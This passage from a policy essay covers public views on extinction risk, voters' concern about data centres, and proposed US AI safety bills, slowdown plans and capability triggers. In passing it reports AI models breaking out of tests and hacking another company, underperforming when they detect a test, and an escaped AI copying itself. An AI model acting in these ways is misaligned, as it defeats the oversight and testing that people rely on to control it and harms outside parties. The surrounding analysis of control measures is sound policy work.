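But anyone who counts deaths should find the first step worse, as the majority did. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and the second only another 1.6 billion. Half of the British participants and six in ten of the Americans still gave that answer after the reminder. The last version describes a happy future with no wars, crime or sadness, which is better than most people expect. In a separate survey, Americans thought the future would be about as good as the present.

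Schubert and colleagues suggest that these attitudes could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. But the attitudes are a better explanation of why people might prioritise nuclear war over AI than of why both receive so little money.

People also do not dismiss extinction as too unlikely. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. The samples were small, and the difference between the countries could be due to chance. The median American also thought that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, and guessed that it spends 2%. That guess is about right if all climate finance counts. The spending tallied earlier for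 dangers other than climate change comes to less than 0.01% of world income.

When asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. Another group ranked it sixth of eight issues, after healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants said extinction would need to be about 30% likely before reducing the risk should come first.

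Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities by making the stakes more obvious. Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a danger to a city of a million people. This lowered the probability of extinction at which they would put preventing it first, from 20% to 9.5%, but hardly affected how they divided resources between extinction and everyday problems. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an outcome's probability by its size. The training didn't change their priorities, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

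People's priorities may be less fixed than Coleman and colleagues suspect. In the two experiments, one untrained group leaned slightly towards preventing extinction and the other towards everyday problems. People's stated priorities evidently depend a good deal on how and when researchers ask about them.

### What politicians gain by preparing

Prevention is a public good, since countries benefit from it whether or not they pay. Suppose a $50 billion programme cuts the chance that everyone dies by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, this is worth $330 billion to Americans but only $6 billion to the 6 million people of Denmark. Denmark would not fund the programme by itself. The United States should, even if nobody else contributed, though it would still prefer that others paid. Free-riding therefore explains neglect by small countries better than neglect by large ones.

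Healy and Malhotra offer an explanation that applies within a country by showing that American voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing before one. They compared federal spending in about 3,100 counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

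Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, that is about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending gained no detectable votes.

Yet preparedness was the better buy. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle. The protection lasts longer than that, but it wears out by about 6% a year, and money invested elsewhere could have earned about 4%. Adding up the benefits over all later cycles gives

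$7.37 / (1.04⁴ × 1.06⁴ − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is an average over past projects. The next project might return less if governments have already funded the most urgent ones, but the return could fall far below $15 before a project no longer covered its cost.

Healy and Malhotra found no support for several explanations of why voters don't reward spending on disaster preparedness. If voters forgot quickly, spending in the last year before an election should have counted for more, but it didn't. If they couldn't tell which president deserved the credit, they should have rewarded projects that began and ended within one term, but they didn't. They didn't reward very large projects either. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, but not when whole communities shared it, as with clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals,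 too little to show whether voters would have rewarded it in that form.

Societies may also prepare too little because people can't see the disasters that preparation prevents. A family knows what it gained from a relief cheque but can't see the flood that a levee stopped. For the same reason, people kept arguing about whether the work to fix the year 2000 computer problem had been necessary. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this explanation or measure the effect of news coverage, which tends to favour rescues over maintenance.

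Applying these results to AI takes some care, because floods recur and superintelligence would arrive only once. The results fit AI's lesser harms best. If AI put many people out of work, a president could win votes by sending them money, but would probably win few for having funded inspections of AI models years earlier. After the worst outcomes, there would be no relief to hand out and no later election, so voters could reward a politician who prepared for them only in advance.

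### When the danger is also a business

AI companies profit from the technology that could cause the danger, which gives them a reason to lobby against restrictions. Each also fears what its rivals will do if it stops developing the technology. Efforts to deflect an asteroid don't face this opposition, because nobody profits from its approach.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AI companies are each worth $1 trillion to their owners and that a catastrophe would destroy both. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 8% if one slows down and 4% if both slow down.

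| What a company does | Fall in risk | Worth to its owners | Business lost to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down alone | 2 points | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Slows down together with the rival | 6 points | $60 billion | None |

Neither company will slow down alone, although both would gain from agreeing to slow down together. The owners also count only their own losses, so even a company with no rivals would take more risk than the public should want. If the catastrophe killed everyone, reducing its risk by two percentage points would be worth $66 trillion to Americans, at $10 million a life. That is 3,300 times what the reduction would be worth to the owners.

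An executive may sincerely fear the race to build superintelligence and still see no use in dropping out of it alone. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it, and he called on the whole industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with much of the warning but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow down Meta's own work.

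Governments reason the same way when they say that China will build superintelligence if America does not. The argument is strongest if China's leaders are determined to go ahead whatever happens. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies that China is also worried about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an agreement. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the Chinese participants were at least as worried about extinction as the Americans. But that was an online sample of 143 people, and their views may have little influence on Beijing.

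Disagreement among experts also makes inaction easier. Astronomers agreed closely about asteroid 2024 YR4, but a senator can find a respected computer scientist to support either leaving AI unregulated or banning it. The 2022 forecasting tournament suggests that experts could take a long time to agree, so waiting for agreement may be less prudent than it sounds.

### Too much fear, or the wrong kind

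Fear can also lead people to do too much. In a 2002 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "probability neglect". When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, which involved little emotion, the answers at the same odds were $1 and $18.

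Probability neglect can make governments spend heavily on a vivid danger while ignoring a less vivid one. Healy and Malhotra suggest that attention to airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 may have been excessive. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans than usual died on the roads in the year after the attacks, because fear led many people to drive instead of fly.

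The surveys show little sign of this kind of panic about human extinction, though it would seem an ideal subject for one. People give extinction a 5% chance and still rank it below homelessness. That could change after a frightening incident, and a government that had to act within a week might ban whatever was in the news, whether or not the ban made anyone safer. Planning beforehand protects against rushed decisions like this as well as against neglect.

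Warnings can also serve the people who give them. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and strict rules may be easier for a large company to obey than for a small one. Lazar and colleagues raised this suspicion about the executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Campaigners and politicians can gain too, since alarm brings in donations and votes. These motives are a reason to check a claim, but they don't prove it false, and people who play down the danger often have money at stake too. A warning deserves more trust when it comes from someone who loses by giving it, such as a researcher who resigns and gives up a salary to speak out, than when it comes from an executive who goes on building and loses very little.

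### What the public wants

In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, but more were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war. In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

Americans are also wary of superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute reported in October 2025 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The Institute campaigns for a ban, but its result fits the polling that Wiblin cited on the pace of AI.

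How people vote is a harder test of how much they care about an issue than the opinions they express. In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues take the poll as an apparent mandate to address AI policy (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

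That reading is generous, because voters could call several things a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption. When voters had to choose one issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In an October poll for NBC, only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites that figure but argues that it would have been zero two years earlier. Reason is a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate the backlash against them.

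### Superintelligence or the electricity bill?

The 56% doesn't distinguish voters who feared extinction from those who feared a noisy data centre nearby. Local ballots show the second worry more clearly. Of 41 measures on data centres, mostly bans, pauses or zoning limits, voters took the restrictive side on all but one or two (published counts differ). Ohio banned data centre construction outright.

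*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers that Talking Points Memo (2026) republished, reports that 65% of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August 2026 opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what campaigners say about superintelligence. Most people, however, were talking about water, noise and power.

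Opposition to data centres isn't entirely separate from views of AI, though. CBS News reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good. Those voters opposed a local data centre, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Dislike of AI may therefore have strengthened objections that people presented as concerns about electricity or water.

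The evidence that the issue decided seats is mixed. The survey researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. But Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason magazine suggests that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish themselves. Voters also didn't clearly regard AI as a Democratic strength. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead in September on which party people trusted to handle it.

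Fear of losing work to AI is even harder to identify in these figures, because voters who had it could have chosen "the economy". Some winning candidates also combined the issues. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres but also called for a pause in AI development. Voters worried about either a nearby data centre or extinction therefore had a reason to support him.

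So data centres and the cost of living probably moved voters more than superintelligence did. The surveys still contradict the claim that the public ignores the risk. People give extinction a substantial probability and want more spent on preventing it, and many would delay superintelligence. But they seldom make the risk their top priority, and politicians can address much of their anger about AI without preparing for superintelligence. For example, if a company responds to Ohio's ban by building in another state, Ohio's voters get what they asked for, but the company is no better able to control the AI it trains there.

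## Which policies are proposed, and which suit an uncertain date?

Ohio's voters banned a kind of building. Politicians, company leaders and campaigners have also proposed rules for the AI itself, ranging from a promise to hire auditors to prison for anyone who builds a superintelligence. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main bills.

Their prospects improved with the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues report that from January the Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. If he vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so about 31 House Republicans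 and 11 Republican senators would have to join all the Democrats.

### Banning superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that companies could do so safely and keep it under control.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also pause work on the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired staff and written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies would then need a federal charter and would have to give regulators access to their systems and facilities. Executives who broke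 the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders took the penalties from the laws against unauthorised development of nuclear weapons.

Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The ban would bind every American company at once, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. It also doesn't depend on predicting when superintelligence will arrive. If superintelligence is 50 years away, forbidding it would sacrifice almost nothing until then, although the pause on today's most powerful systems would cause some losses immediately.

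The main difficulty is the bill's definition, which covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a far higher threshold for superintelligence, which must outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The bill's threshold is not far above the one they set for AGI. An earlier summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), set it lower still by including systems that only "match" people. A low threshold gives a margin of safety, but it also forbids useful systems that few people would call superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when gains across many abilities become unacceptable.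 Courts would then have to rely on that judgement to send people to prison.

The bill had little chance in the outgoing Congress, and Sanders intends to revive it in January.

### Testing models and blocking dangerous ones

Three other bills would let companies keep developing advanced AI under supervision. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. The table also includes the narrower AI Kill Switch Act.

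| Bill | Who checks the models? | What could the government do? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the licence that a release would require | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
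| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but set no binding safety standards | Rewritten by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No outside checker; developers must keep a working off switch | Order a slowdown or shutdown | In a House committee since July, with a sponsor from each party |

Representative Sara Jacobs argues for the SAFE AI Act in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She objects that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Under the draft, evaluators would test models before developers use them internally as well as before release. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim damages.

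The SAFE draft is also the only one of these bills that directly limits the speed of AI development. Regulators could cap growth in a company's AI capabilities or in the resources it puts into them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect allow regulators to ban fully automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would do this work, but its current budget of $10 million a year is too small to put evaluators inside every leading company.

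The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts avoid some of this problem by relying on outside organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends that choice in the original FRONTIER Act, arguing that adequate safety tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't tell when they have tested it enough. Supporters therefore want licensed private verifiers to develop the science quickly and report to CAISI at least twice a year. The verifiers would also give attorneys general the evidence they need to ask a court to block a model.

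Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that outside testers can't change what a company does without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. An auditor paid by the company also has a reason not to upset it. Audits have more force when backed by the power to refuse a licence, but licensing can also protect the large companies that can afford to comply.

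The FRONTIER Act's history shows how hard it is to keep both parties behind a bill. It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended state AI rules for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state rules made it harmful on balance. The version introduced in July, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would still have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. Trahan's rewrite keeps stronger state laws and adds audits of AI that helps to build its successors, but Obernolte has not signed on. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state laws. The bipartisan Senate talks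 had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The Kill Switch Act requires less and could take effect sooner. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it after the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack, which began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outsiders. Congress could cover such attacks by extending the bill to internal models and to tests that affect outside computers.

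### Slowing development down

More than 1,000 employees of major AI companies signed a petition in July calling for a mechanism to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. They did not get that mechanism, but on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for a slower pace.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists five rules that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to write into law. Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and evaluators inside the company would have the same kind of access as employees. The company would then wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later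 ones. Finally, the government could stop training or deployment if capabilities passed a limit without matching progress in safety.

The waiting period works as a speed limit. If each model helps to build the next, and the company must wait W days before using it, the number of generations in a year can't exceed

365/W

however fast the AI works. That is about four with a 90-day wait and six with a 60-day wait. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which would allow 26. A company that now takes months to develop a model would hardly notice the 14 days, but the same company would notice 90 days very much if AI cut development to a few weeks. The rule has a gap, because a company might advance through many small improvements, none of them large enough to count as a much more capable model.

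Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. This is a real sacrifice, and better evidence of sincerity than an essay. However, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that a leaked bill Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers in October was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic's November plan is much stricter, so legislators should hold the company to it when the detailed lobbying begins.

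Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, and the limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman explains that even a well-intentioned AI might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

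OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model divides a text into N pieces and gives the whole text a probability P, then

perplexity = P^(−1/N)

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives each correct piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. But if two models give the same text a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, and one divides it into 10 pieces and the other into 20, their perplexities are 8 and 2.8, although they predict the text equally well. Engineers can correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but they can't easily correct for a model that saw the text in training.

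OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a perplexity limit on 22 November. He admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures, because they come from internal code. The limit could be a useful early warning, but it would be a poor way to prove that anybody had broken a rule.

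The larger weakness of OpenAI's plan is that it relies on agreement between companies. It doesn't specify a first limit, an outside verifier or a penalty for companies that ignore the limit, whereas Amodei would have the state decide these things. American competition law may also restrict what rival companies can agree to. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, although Altman said in September that companies needn't wait for an exemption to start work on safety (The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

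Both plans were only proposals in early December. Casar replied to Amodei that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) thought slower development would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Slowing development helps only if researchers can solve the problem in the extra time, and nobody knows how much time they need.

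### Voluntary promises

In June, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and gave the government early access to them (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The arrangement has some practical effect, since OpenAI obtained government clearance before it released GPT-5.6 (Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire safety auditors.

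On 16 November, ahead of the deadline, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place six people inside the company for four months to find out, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but complains that they will not get the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

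Supporters of voluntary promises can reasonably say that these evaluators will be at work long before Congress has finished drafting a bill. But if six companies each have a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all six keep it is

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

if their decisions are independent. Competition would make the odds worse, since each company that breaks the promise gives the others a reason to follow. Amodei makes a similar argument for turning voluntary promises into law, because one company's withdrawal could be enough to endanger the public.

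### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. These duties apply to models on the European market, so a system that an American company used only in its own laboratory might not be covered.

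Several American states have passed AI laws while Congress has debated. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report any critical incident (Tam, in *United States*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut protects employees who report risks. In November, California published recommendations for further laws, including ways for the state to respond to an AI emergency (Varona, 2026, in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

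These laws mostly give the public and officials more information. They give governments little power to stop a dangerous system, and enforcement has hardly begun. Transformer reported in the summer that a release by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might already have broken California's law.

The common objection is that different rules in 50 states burden companies and slow innovation. The Trump administration agrees, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's efforts to remove regulations it considers burdensome. Early in 2026, administration officials called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state's Republican-controlled senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author then unseated a state senator. A federal minimum would reduce the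 differences between states without forcing any of them to weaken its rules, though companies would still have to follow stricter state rules.

### Agreements between countries

After Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, Axios reported. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other. But neither country has agreed to limit what its companies build.

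*AI 2040: Plan A*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, calls for the two governments to go much further and agree to pause the training of frontier models until alignment research has made enough progress. A joint pause would address the objection that a country that holds back alone gives the other the lead. However, either government might cheat, and there is no agreed method of inspection for confirming that the other has stopped.

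In September, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and asked governments for global safety rules. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted no part of international AI regulation. The United States can veto any binding Council decision, so the UN can't impose such rules while he holds that view.

### The case against restraint

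Every rule that delays advanced AI also delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so medicine that prevented one death in a hundred would save 600,000 lives for every year it came sooner. Amodei cites these benefits among his reasons for calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Delayed benefits are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against an audit. A ban on superintelligence could still allow narrower systems that design drugs, though the Sanders bill might stop some of the general systems that would help most.

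Trump's most frequent argument is about rivals. Business Today's *'No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness'* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept going, a three-month American pause would cut that lead to six months, and an 18-month pause would leave American companies nine months behind. A lead therefore gives a country some time for caution, which is why Amodei combines his safety rules with a demand to stop shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

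American policy has been inconsistent on this point. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Defenders of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That may be right, but a government that allows the sales has a weaker claim that it can't accept the delay of a 90-day safety check.

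Altman worries about concentrated power as well as loss of control, since one company or country with an extraordinarily powerful AI could impose its views on everyone else. Restraint can reduce that danger by slowing the leader and giving competitors time to catch up. But a licensing system may increase it by leaving only a few companies in the market, and a department that could inspect every laboratory and confiscate any model would itself be very powerful. Independent courts and published decisions would reduce the danger with little loss of safety.

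### What can wait for better AI?

Some problems might be easier to solve once AI is much more capable. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to bring a century of progress in a decade, ask which problems can wait. A problem can wait if it will become urgent only after powerful and trustworthy AI is available to help, and if people will still be free to solve it then. Paying for pensions if people live to 200 probably meets both conditions.

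A problem needs attention now if it will arrive before advanced AI can help solve it. For example, a moderately capable AI might help someone design a pathogen years before a better one could design a defence against it. A problem also needs attention now if the opportunity to act will close. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows which will lead, but a country that had already won would have little reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people can influence who gets help from advanced AI and how soon, and these choices also come early.

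People can leave some of the work of controlling AI until AI can help, but not all of it, because they would be asking a system for help before they knew whether to trust it. AI may soon write better safety tests than people can, so Congress has little reason to put today's tests into a statute. It has more reason to decide now who may enter a laboratory, who can stop a model and who is told about an incident. Officials could then update the tests as the science improves.

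### The 18-month delay

Some of these measures are worth having whenever superintelligence arrives, and even if it never does. Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, secure model weights and a tested off switch also help against ordinary accidents and criminals, and they cost little compared with stopping development. The date matters mainly because these measures have to be in place before anyone needs them.

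Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this its biggest problem. The cost of the delay depends on how soon advanced AI might arrive. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and there are m years until the chance reaches 50%, then the chance that it arrives within t years is

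1 − 2^(−t/m)

m is about 7 for the summit attendees' median forecast of 2033 and about 21 for the AI researchers' forecast of 2047. The table adds an earlier forecast and compares three delays. The Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days, while a treaty might take five years.

| Even odds of AGI | Chance that it arrives within 90 days | Within 18 months | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
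| In 3 years | 6% | 29% | 69% |
| In 7 years | 2% | 14% | 39% |
| In 21 years | 1% | 5% | 15% |

On the 2033 forecast, cutting the delay from 18 months to 90 days would lower the chance that AGI arrives before the rules by 11 percentage points. If having the rules in force on time would reduce the risk of extinction by just a tenth of a percentage point, the longer delay would add about 0.011 points to that risk. Avoiding this increase would be worth roughly $380 billion to Americans at $10 million a life. Superintelligence might come years after AGI, but by then it could be too late to start supervising the companies. Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, but if the SAFE bill passed in January, its limits on that process wouldn't start until the middle of 2028.

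Some delay is reasonable, because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards, and rules written in 90 days might be vague enough for a court to strike down. But the emergency power would be of little use in the meantime, because the secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies to say when to use it, and even OpenAI took a week in July to discover what its agents had done.

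Congress could solve much of this by phasing in the measures. Incident reports and access for a few evaluators could begin within 90 days, and the full safety standards could follow at 18 months. It could also give CAISI more money before passing any bill. Supporters of a stricter bill should count a year of negotiation as part of the delay before it takes effect. Even so, a bill that passes a year from now and takes effect 90 days later protects people three months sooner than one that passes today and takes effect in 18 months.

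### Rules that start when AI reaches a threshold

With a capability trigger, lawmakers don't have to choose a date. Congress could pass a rule now that would take effect only when an AI did something specified, such as carrying out most of a company's research or copying itself to outside computers. The rule would start early without another vote if progress was quick, and would cost companies almost nothing if progress stalled.

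The trigger must come early enough for officials to act on it. Suppose the relevant ability doubles every d months and the response takes L months to prepare. The trigger then has to be no higher than

2^(−L/d)

of the level at which the danger begins. If ability doubles every four months, a response that takes three months needs a trigger at about 59% of the dangerous level. One that takes 18 months needs a trigger at about 4%, where the danger would still look remote and companies would call the rule premature. Preparing the response beforehand allows a higher and more credible trigger.

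Several current bills use easier measures instead. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ operations in training, which regulators can estimate before a model exists. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after two years a company could train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the threshold. The regulator would therefore need to lower the threshold regularly or add tests of what models can do. Those tests can also fail, because a model may detect a test and underperform. It would be safer to apply the rule to any model that reaches either the computing threshold or a set level of ability in tests.

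Treaties, new inspection methods and basic research on alignment may all take years, and no trigger can hurry them much. They should start now, because the table suggests that slow measures could be ready in time even if AGI is expected soon. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within three years, a treaty that takes five years has a 31% chance of being ready first. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within 21 years, the treaty's chance rises to 85%. Faster measures should start alongside the slow ones, to protect people if the treaty comes too late.

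### Tools borrowed from other dangers

Nuclear-style inspection could work best for AI hardware. Training a leading model takes very large numbers of scarce chips, and inspectors could count them in a data centre much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's uranium against its records. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped restricted chips reach China show why a seller's records aren't enough. Inspection would work much less well for finished models, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Evaluators inside the companies would have to cover that risk, and they would need legal authority to see what the companies would prefer to hide.

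Alert thresholds could also work for AI, as long as they depended on observable events. Astronomers use a 1% chance of asteroid impact as their threshold, and governments have 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization about a possible emergency. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report. If an escaped AI doubled its copies every three days, one copy would become 32 by the time the report was due. A company could meet a 24-hour deadline by sending a brief warning before it knew the cause and a full account later.

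Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed another tool from banking, the charter. Under her framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)). The threat of revoking a charter would give regulators far more influence than the threat of a fine. But charters would last ten years, and the 2033 forecast implies a better than even chance that AGI would arrive before the first renewal.

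Reserves need the most adaptation. No stockpile would protect against a superintelligence the way a vaccine protects against influenza, but hospitals could keep clean backups, spare computers that never connect to the internet and staff who can work without AI. Governments could keep engineers on call to find and delete copies of an AI that have escaped. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House plans to respond rapidly to incidents, but its members can only gather facts and advise Congress. Reserves like these would help against an AI that people could still shut down. To keep them usable, hospitals would have to switch off their AI for a day now and then and check whether staff could still treat patients.
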